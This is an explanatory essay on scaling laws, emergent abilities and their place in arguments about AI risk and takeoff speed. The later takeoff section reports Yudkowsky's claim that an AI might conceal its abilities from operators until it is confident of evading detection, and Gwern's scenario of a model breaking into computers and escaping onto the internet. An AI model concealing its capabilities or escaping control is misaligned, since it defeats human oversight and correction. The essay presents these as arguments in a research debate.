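Each of these curves describes a family of models that share an architecture, a kind of data and a way of splitting text into tokens. Within that family and the tested range, the curves predict loss very well. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning, so loss figures from different families are not directly comparable.

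Predictions beyond the tested range depend heavily on the shape of the formula. Under a pure power law, loss keeps falling towards zero, which can't be right for language because nobody can predict every word. Adding a constant for the unpredictable part gives a curve that looks almost the same at first but later flattens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises this concern about extrapolation and compares power laws with exponential curves, which level off much sooner. When the amount of data varied, the power laws fit the results with 50 to 100 times less squared error. This rules out early flattening within the measured range, but it can't show where loss would level off beyond that range.

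The largest training runs, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, use roughly 300 times GPT-3's compute. The GPT-3 formula gives a loss of about 1.3 at that scale. Newer models have different data and designs, so their reported losses can't be used to check that number.

It is also hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that it would be hard to deny understanding to a model that predicted text that well. *Scaling Language Models* lists GPT-3 at 0.62 bits per byte on one collection of web text and 0.98 on posts from the technology forum Hacker News. A byte is roughly one character of English, so the first figure is below Gwern's threshold, yet Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 struggled with tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison is rough, because some texts are easier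 to predict than others and GPT-3 had trained on similar web pages. But whether a model meets the threshold depends so much on the choice of text that the threshold is a poor marker of general intelligence.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* provides another reason for caution. It reports that small transformers learned to predict random walks, sequences made by moving at random between linked points in a network. Their loss fell along power laws about as clean as those for natural language, and sometimes cleaner. A falling loss therefore shows that a model is getting better at predicting its data, even if there is little to learn from that data.

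People discussing these curves easily move from claims about loss to claims about ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion of GPT-3 in which one participant said that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Kaplan and colleagues were more careful, warning that smooth improvement in loss may hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

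### The supply of text

Chinchilla made text a more pressing constraint. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that if text stays fixed while the model grows, the gains shrink. Their combined formula shows how:

*L* = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / *D*]^0.103

With their training set of 22 billion tokens, a model of 1.5 billion parameters gets a loss of about 2.3. As *N* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same, so the loss remains above about 2.0 however large the model is. Training on ten times as much text lowers that limit to about 1.6.

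Under Hoffmann's rule, training text must grow with the square root of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute then needs about 32 times the text, compared with about 6 times under Kaplan's rule. In practice, developers have quickly increased the amount of text they use. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3.

Usable text is much scarcer than raw text. Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. They trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages, accepting a little memorisation in exchange for better text. Repetition and selection both extend the supply, but a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one of equal quality. Generated data is unlimited,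 but as the random walks show, a model can follow a perfect power law on data that contains nothing useful.

It is unclear how soon the supply of human text will limit training. Sutton and Patel both expect it to run out, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030. Under Hoffmann's rule, that growth would require about 11 times as much text as today's largest runs use. It would require more if those runs already repeat much of their data, and less if better data selection lets models learn more from each page.

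Recent measurements give no sign that the basic curve has failed. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained standard language models as a baseline for a newer kind, and found that their loss and best size again followed approximate power laws over the compute budgets it tested. If cost rises in line with compute, a run ten times larger than today's biggest would cost around $5 billion, and at the slope of the GPT-3 formula it would lower the loss by about a tenth. Developers could expect that improvement and still decide to spend the money elsewhere, so their recent shift towards post-training and extra compute at the time of use is compatible with the curve still holding.

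## How scaling results became an argument about danger

People argued that AI could be dangerous long before anyone fitted a scaling curve, and their early arguments relied much more on research insight than on compute.

### A few insights and a self-improving program

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how machines might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought a small project might find a few deep insights into intelligence and write a program that could improve its own code. Each improvement would help the program find the next, so the project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, which would leave nobody far ahead.

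The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treated the speed at which a system gets smarter as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Improvement could be easy if one missing insight had held researchers back for years while computers got faster. Once somebody found that insight, the system might jump from below human level to far above it.

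*Foom & Doom 1* is a recent version of this picture that takes language models into account. It predicts that the dangerous systems will come from a different kind of AI, and estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. It contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

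On the insight-driven picture, nobody can work out a date from the growth of compute. The picture also doesn't require opaque systems, because the builders might understand their program quite well and still fail to give it safe goals. It therefore doesn't depend on whether scaling works. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* says that the case for worry "long predates LLMs" (large language models), and that its author would even feel "slightly less concerned" if systems of today's type turned out to be enough.

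In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario he called prosaic AI, in which existing methods reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) without anyone learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works. Safety researchers could then start at once on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, because the dangerous systems would resemble ones they could already study. Christiano offered this as a possibility worth preparing for, and four years later GPT-3 made it look likely.

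### Gwern's essay

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3. He had suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss still followed the curve. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that.

He calls the general pattern the "blessings of scale". In most research, he writes, small things are hard and large things are impossible. With neural networks, he argues, faults that seem to need clever new designs often disappear when the network, the data and the compute are all large enough. One of his examples is a video game with many levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels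 they had never seen. His explanation is that networks memorise when they can, and learn a general rule only when the data are too varied to memorise.

Gwern used the strong and weak forms of the scaling hypothesis to explain how two companies behaved. He thought DeepMind held the weak form and was working through the abilities of a mammal's brain one at a time, looking for the right algorithm for each, which he guessed would take another decade or two. He thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form, which meant it needed only money. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, and he argued that the hardware for much larger models already existed. This is close to Bostrom's case in which computers keep getting faster while a key idea is missing, except that Gwern thought people already had the idea and lacked only the conviction to pay for it.

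In a footnote to the essay, Gwern estimates when a model would match a person at predicting text. He assumes that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's and extends the GPT-3 formula, an extrapolation he calls irresponsible. Matching a person would then take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That would happen in about 2027 if the compute in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in about 2038 if developers waited until such a run cost about $1 billion. Neither date deserves much weight, because the formula is so flat that raising the assumed human loss by a tenth cuts the necessary compute about sevenfold. The faster schedule has not held, since compute has grown more slowly than it assumed and the largest runs are still far short of 2.2 million times GPT-3's. But the formula also leaves out everything that developers have since gained from post-training.

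The essay is harshest about AI researchers, who Gwern says have "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and didn't learn from their failed predictions. He calls their reassurances about AI risk meaningless because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true. This reasoning is sound, since a statement people would make in either case is not evidence for either. But it only removes a reason for calm, without providing evidence of danger, and it applies equally to warnings from anyone who would have raised the alarm however GPT-3 had performed.

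Gwern then asks what larger future models would learn and answers, "I don't know." He also asks whether anyone knows and answers, "Not that I know of." In a December 2020 note, he adds that almost no researcher had been willing to say on record which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

The admission has been important to the risk argument ever since, because it means developers may create a dangerous ability without knowing it in advance. This unpredictability is a separate problem from opacity. It also makes it harder to argue that the danger is imminent, since nobody can say whether a model trained with a thousand times more compute would learn anything dangerous.

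In an appendix, Gwern explains why he thinks the result might be dangerous. GPT-3 learned to predict text written by people who have goals and make plans, so it learned to imitate planners, and a good enough imitation of a planner does plan. Removing human text from the training data might not help, because treating a system as if it had a goal is a useful shortcut even for predicting where a river will flow, and a network might discover that shortcut in data about nature. He concedes that how much data this would take is an empirical question, and that nobody can say beforehand which datasets are safe. Here scaling supports both premises, since more compute produces the ability to plan and nobody can tell when a network has acquired it.

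Gwern's technical forecasts were more accurate than his forecasts about companies. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because the launch of ChatGPT panicked them into doing so. Both errors made him underestimate how fast money would arrive. He also noted that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy chip factories and set progress back for years, so even the strong form of the scaling hypothesis can be used to predict a date only if the supply of chips holds.

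### The argument in four steps

The best early statement of the argument comes from someone who rejected it. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft, attributes roughly the same argument to Gwern and to "bmk", the online name of the researcher Leo Gao, and sets it out like this:

1. Developers can keep lowering loss with more compute and data, without new concepts, so somebody will.
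2. Loss might keep falling until only the true unpredictability of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough, at affordable scales, to make models meaningfully smarter.

nost accepts the first three steps. They say where scaling ends up but give no idea of how long it takes, and the answer might be ten times more compute or a number with a hundred zeros. The abilities that matter could even be hidden in the last tiny sliver of loss. So the case for imminence depends on the fourth step, and according to nost the usual evidence for that step was simply that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2.

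nost had several reasons to doubt this evidence. Researchers had tested GPT-3 mostly by prompting it, but a language model is trained to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be wrong. Prompting therefore underestimates what any model can do. It can also exaggerate the gain from scale, because larger models are better at guessing what the prompt is asking for. The pseudonymous researcher janus found that when GPT-3 failed at translating French without examples, it had often not attempted a translation at all. The examples told a competent translator what job to do, which is much less than teaching it French.

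The other main piece of evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large, training it a little further on each task, and GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks with only examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little. nost also found larger models better at everything, but only in that they went for longer before writing nonsense. One GPT-3 sample began as an accurate article about a Harry Potter film, then described Dumbledore dying, described him alive again in the hospital wing, and ended as an unrelated film review.

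In a comment, janus replied that many tasks need a long chain of steps to go right. On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, one at 99% succeeds 37% of the time, and one at 99.9% succeeds about 90% of the time. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one. nost answered that ordinary writing also takes many steps and improves smoothly, so the effect appears only when a model's reliability is passing through this range. This limits janus's point, but the point still matters for danger, because breaking into a computer network takes a long chain of steps.

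nost added notes four months later, withdrawing full endorsement of some claims and reporting early results from a large set of tests in which some abilities did seem to switch on at around 100 billion parameters. One forecast has aged badly. nost expected larger language models to stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of it, yet models built on them have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reinforcement learning did much of that work, so the medals do not prove the fourth step as nost stated it, which was about loss. They do show that people who dismissed the risk because of the fourth step were relying on too narrow an account of how models would improve.

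### Later writing about risk

Gao had taken up the same argument in a 2021 post about what larger language models would mean for alignment. He expected models to form better internal pictures of the world as their loss fell, and he asked how people would get them to use that knowledge as intended. In this post, scaling makes the problem urgent, so it mainly supports the claim of imminence. Gao has since worked on interpretability at OpenAI and is just as blunt about opacity. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes him as saying in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

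In his 2023 survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman uses scaling to support both premises. He reports that models predictably become more capable as investment grows, even without targeted innovation, but that many important behaviours appear unpredictably along the way. He adds that experts cannot yet interpret models' inner workings and have no reliable technique for steering them. Gwern had reached the first two points by extrapolating from GPT-3, and Bowman could present them as common findings. Bowman gives no date for dangerous AI, so his survey is better support for expecting further growth than for thinking that danger is imminent.

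Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* brought dates back into the argument. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added up, in factors of ten, the growth in training compute, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was quite plausible, and that automated researchers could then speed up AI research enormously. This brings back the self-improving program of 2008, with scaled-up models in place of the small team's insights. Aschenbrenner also assumed that new ideas would keep arriving on trend, which is a stronger assumption than that compute will keep growing. He used scaling to argue that AGI could come soon. He thought that people could probably solve alignment, though not easily on his timetable.

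Patel (2023) had argued more cautiously in *Will scaling work?* that powerful AI could arrive by 2040 or much sooner if scaling kept producing better and more general models, but that the path looked much longer if it didn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) has the opposite emphasis. Its publisher accuses companies of "aggressively scaling up systems they don't understand", and gives no narrower estimate for the arrival of superintelligence than "years or decades". MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, takes nearer dates from an interview with Dario Amodei, which it quotes in its essay *The Problem*. Amodei calls himself "a believer in exponentials" and says that ASL-4, a high tier in Anthropic's scheme for grading dangerous models, could come between 2025 and 2028.

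In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares use scaling to argue that AI systems are opaque. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), they say that AI researchers set out to discover the principles of intelligence, made slow progress, and turned to growing systems instead, much as a gardener supplies soil and water without knowing about DNA. Yudkowsky once expected insight into intelligence to produce the dangerous system, but he now treats the lack of that insight as part of the danger. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast these systems with Deep Blue, whose engineers, they say, could have stated exactly what every number in the program meant.

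Opacity alone harms nobody, so Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument from evolution. Evolution rewarded ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it produced a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, which has no calories. They argue that training likewise rewards behaviour and may leave a model with inner drives that only happened to produce that behaviour. Developers can't check drives they can't read, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that even seeing what is in an AI's head doesn't let you arrange it to your liking. They limit their conclusion to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, and their argument does not depend on when it is built.

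### The same results as grounds for optimism

A later version of Christiano's point that familiar methods give safety researchers something to work on appears in *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. If capability grows mainly with scale, the chapter explains, its path may be predictable enough for people to prepare safety measures in advance. This argument keeps the claim that advanced AI could arrive soon and treats the smoothness of the scaling curves as a reason for hope. But the curves predict loss, and Gwern admitted that nobody could say which abilities would come with a given loss.

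CeSIA's textbook also teaches a milder form of the weak scaling hypothesis than Gwern's. In the textbook, scale is still the main driver, with only incremental improvements needed alongside it, whereas Gwern's version requires people to invent each algorithm. Someone who learns the milder version will think that even the weak hypothesis implies steady progress, and so will find imminence easier to believe than a reader of Gwern would.

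Another hopeful argument extends the blessings of scale to safety, on the grounds that if greater size fixes a model's faults, it might fix the dangerous ones too. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest vision models would, without special research, become robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. In a 2025 note, he called the prediction "not yet proven" and added that researchers had abandoned this line of work, partly because they had moved to smaller models.

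Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, claimed in a 2023 briefing to the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models being black boxes, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. They also report that John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" but said he didn't care much about the issue.

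More careful optimists accept that the models are opaque but question whether that makes them unmanageable. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to *The Problem*, is about 70% confident that people already have the basic ideas they need for alignment, and thinks much of the remaining work is telling the good ideas from the bad and combining them. Scaling curves neither support nor undermine that estimate, which is a judgement about alignment research. The blogger also worries about how widely experts disagree.

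Others also expect rapid progress but think it will bring both good and bad results. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the jump between the barely coherent language models of 2019 and the fluent ones of early 2023, and sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. The possible results it lists include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, but also large improvements in quality of life and in how people make collective decisions.

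## Whether lower prediction error predicts new abilities

Scaling laws predict only loss, so anyone who uses them to argue that dangerous AI is near also needs a way to infer a model's abilities from its loss.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the smooth loss curves with published results on single tasks. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. They argue that any one task is a tiny slice of what a model predicts, so accuracy on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

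Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, point out that a harmful ability could appear just as abruptly as addition did.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Using mostly other people's results, they plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models and looked for tasks where scores stayed at chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. One such task, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues thought its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute,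 so scaling up was enough for this task.

The survey also gives evidence that newer models can gain an ability at a smaller scale than these thresholds suggest. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA stayed near it. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain PaLM's advantage.

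### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps succeed independently, each with probability *p*, the model gets credit with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
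|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it barely raises the score for the whole task. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 adds only about two correct steps, yet it raises the score from 11% to 90%. Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's 100-step example.

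Small tests and widely spaced models make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test. And since developers train few very large models, two successive models can easily fall on either side of the steep stretch.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on multiplication and addition problems with the GPT-3 family. When they gave credit only for exact answers, accuracy on the longer problems jumped as model size grew. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

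*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also reports that over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed by hand from BIG-Bench appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option, so on a yes-or-no question a move from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a zero into full marks. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two scores, because scores used on most tasks would account for most of the jumps anyway. Rescoring the same tasks was a better test, and LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probability and the true outcome.

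An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that the result may put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". The paper claims only that some reported jumps are products of the analysis, and it says that this does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

For many dangerous tasks, the all-or-nothing score is what matters. An AI system that completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score arguably depends on what people care about. If harm comes only when the whole task succeeds, a smooth rise in per-step accuracy still produces a sudden rise in harm. Per-step accuracy is useful as a warning if somebody tracks it.

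The loss per step on a task is also hard to infer from the general loss curve. If the steps are independent, the negative logarithm of the task score equals the number of steps times the loss per step. On three-digit addition, the score rose from 8% to 80% between two GPT-3 models, so the negative logarithm fell from 2.53 to 0.22. The loss per step therefore fell about elevenfold, however many steps an addition takes. The GPT-3 formula gives a fall in average loss of only about 12% between the same two models. The improvement at addition may well have been smooth, but it was much faster than the improvement in average loss, and a forecaster would have had to measure it separately on smaller models.

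To predict a new ability from lower prediction error, a forecaster has to think of the task first. Ganguli and colleagues note that even after a model is finished, its developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to type the right input. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

Finding a smooth curve after an ability has appeared is different from predicting the ability. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they add that this didn't enable them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

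Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated) surveys several examples. Du and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on two broad knowledge tests, and the jumps remained under the Brier score. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, a model learned essentially none of them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. Above a critical share or model size, it began to learn them, and even the loss changed sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures of a small model shifted together, which pass/fail scoring would not easily explain.

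In the most informative experiment in the survey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on counting and addition, varying the random start. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had failed. Larger networks were steadily more likely to succeed. In a further experiment with language models, the split remained when performance was measured with a smooth score. If the largest models behave like this, a developer who can afford only one run at full size can't know beforehand whether the model will learn an ability, even with a perfect forecast of the odds.

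By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. This doesn't contradict Zhao's result, because averaging over so many differently trained models would blur jumps that happen at different sizes. The curves were also hard to extrapolate. They rose and fell in waves, and on three of the harder tests the scores declined beyond a certain model size.

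### Equal loss, different abilities

If each ability appeared at a fixed level of loss, a forecaster could predict it without understanding how it arises. Du and colleagues found some support for this. On tests that included school mathematics problems, their models performed near chance until their loss fell below a critical value, then improved quickly. The critical value was about the same for models of different sizes. This evidence suggests that loss predicts abilities better than model size does, but researchers still have to find the critical value for each ability.

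Elhady and colleagues (2025) found a case where loss did not predict ability. They continued training two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to teach them Basque, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque with 20% English. The two copies ended with almost the same loss on new Basque text but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. The copy trained only on Basque had quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which could not be detected from its loss on Basque text. Developers who keep the same mix of data as models grow are less likely to have this problem. The seven-point gap is also far smaller than the jumps Wei and colleagues collected, so this case doesn't show that loss is usually misleading, only that it can be.

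### Forecasts for larger models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to predict the results of larger models from those of smaller ones, and their predictions of loss are very accurate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a formula to small models and predicts the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, more than ten times larger than any in the fit, with an error of 0.47%.

Test scores are harder to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. However, the fit leaves out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such results were too noisy. This rule would exclude the model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 in the ten-step example. The method works for abilities that small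 models already show, but the risk argument is mostly about abilities they don't show yet.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds such forecasts useful only if the largest model used to fit them has at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Within that range, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate is about 10%, so forecasts fall between 47% and 54% for a true pass rate of 50%, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for a true rate of 1%. The forecasts are much worse for the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds, which is the chance that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

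Other studies do not rely on a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on the past results of openly available models to extrapolate their scores. Its average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. No single curve fits all the tasks, because some scores rise steadily while others level off or get worse with scale. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) sorts test questions into groups of similar difficulty, extrapolates only the groups whose scores follow a regular pattern in small models, and uses those groups to estimate the score on the whole test.

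An average error of two or three points would be good enough for most planning, but scores averaged over many tests are the easiest to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that compute predicts combined performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. This fits Ganguli's comparison with weather and seasons, and a dangerous ability is more like a day's weather than a season. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls scaling laws for particular tasks "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss. It also cites work showing that when developers train their models on the test tasks, scores can look more predictable than they are.

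### Whether the claim about abilities can be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, about loss, from a strong version, about unexpected new abilities, and ask what result would refute each. The weak version would clearly be refuted if loss stopped falling as compute grew. They find it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only for the abilities that are supposed to come with it. The strong version is harder to refute because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so if one model lacks an ability, a believer can still expect it in the next.

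Wei and colleagues come close to making an unfalsifiable claim when they call tasks that models can't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", although they also allow that some abilities may never emerge. The Word in Context benchmark shows that such predictions are sometimes right. But an unfalsifiable claim doesn't help predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, and it gives no reason to think that one won't.

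Their other objection is that nobody has validated the tests for language models. Psychologists trust intelligence tests for people partly because scores on different tests rise and fall together, which suggests they measure the same thing. Journalists have reported an IQ of 150 for GPT-4, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the number meaningless because models' scores don't show the same pattern. Tests of whether an animal grasps what others believe make sense for apes, which evolved cooperating and competing with each other, but there is no comparable account for language models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin don't conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

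This objection matters more for claims about general intelligence than for claims about danger. We can check whether a system got into a computer network without a theory of machine cognition, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves say that cognitive ability ultimately shows in reliably successful action. The objection matters for anyone who treats a rising average of exam scores as progress towards human-level intelligence, because the average may not measure that.

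They recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before running an experiment. The forecasting studies partly meet this standard, since their formulas give exact numbers that can be wrong, but they mostly check those numbers against existing models. Before a training run, a developer could go further and publish a prediction of the share of attempts in which the new model will complete a particular break-in exercise.

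## Smooth progress and warning time: evidence from capability trends

Even if nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will gain, people might still get warning of the dangerous ones. If progress is continuous, meaning that abilities build up gradually and each system resembles the one before it, a weak version of a dangerous ability will appear before a strong one, and developers and governments can study the weak version and react. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous ability and the point at which it can do great harm.

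Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* is about how quickly AI will go from having modest effects to transforming the world. Christiano expected that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world almost as much. He therefore predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice.

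He also had an economic reason. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he wrote, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform it. Scaling curves seem to support this. Under the GPT-3 formula, halving the compute raises the loss by only 3.4%, so a model trained for half the money should be nearly as good, if abilities follow loss.

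*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why takeoff speed matters for safety. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate, so they can test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, most people may still expect transformative AI to be thirty years away when it arrives, and alignment methods have to work without trial and error.

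A gradual takeoff, which Christiano called "slow takeoff", need not come late or take long. By "slow" he meant that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

### Smooth inputs and sudden results

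Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful system will always have precursors, but denied that they must have a noticeable effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost could. Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with an average of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting rate, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days rather than five years.

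Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies work on usefulness directly and will find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build reactors. He concluded that some designs generalise far beyond the tasks they were selected for, and that AI researchers might find one.

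Christiano's reply is a good reason not to treat the chimpanzee case as a forecast. But GPT-3 fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Christiano's, because its ability to learn new tasks from examples was a side effect of its training. Developers now spend much more effort training models directly for useful work, so the comparison with evolution should weaken over time.

Yudkowsky gave two further reasons why gradual progress might not be visible. Regulation can keep weak AI from having much effect, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when trials and approvals take most of it. An AI might also hide what it can do. One that could conceal 95% of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while one confident of concealing everything might act. On this view, even the smoothest growth in ability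 could produce no warning signs until the end.

In an online discussion of the debate, Gwern used his earlier point, that loss does not reveal which abilities will follow, to argue against the gradual view. One participant had judged from results on a standard text-prediction test that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster at what loss a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, and the forecaster offering only to extend the line. Yudkowsky agreed, and said we could predict the sudden events from the trend lines if we had watched the same thing happen on a few other planets and knew where on the lines the events fell.

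Christiano responded that people extrapolate performance on tasks they care about, and he offered to forecast revenue, benchmarks or any other quantity Yudkowsky named. His offer has the same limits as the forecasting studies, which only work for tasks that someone has thought to measure and that small models can already do a little.

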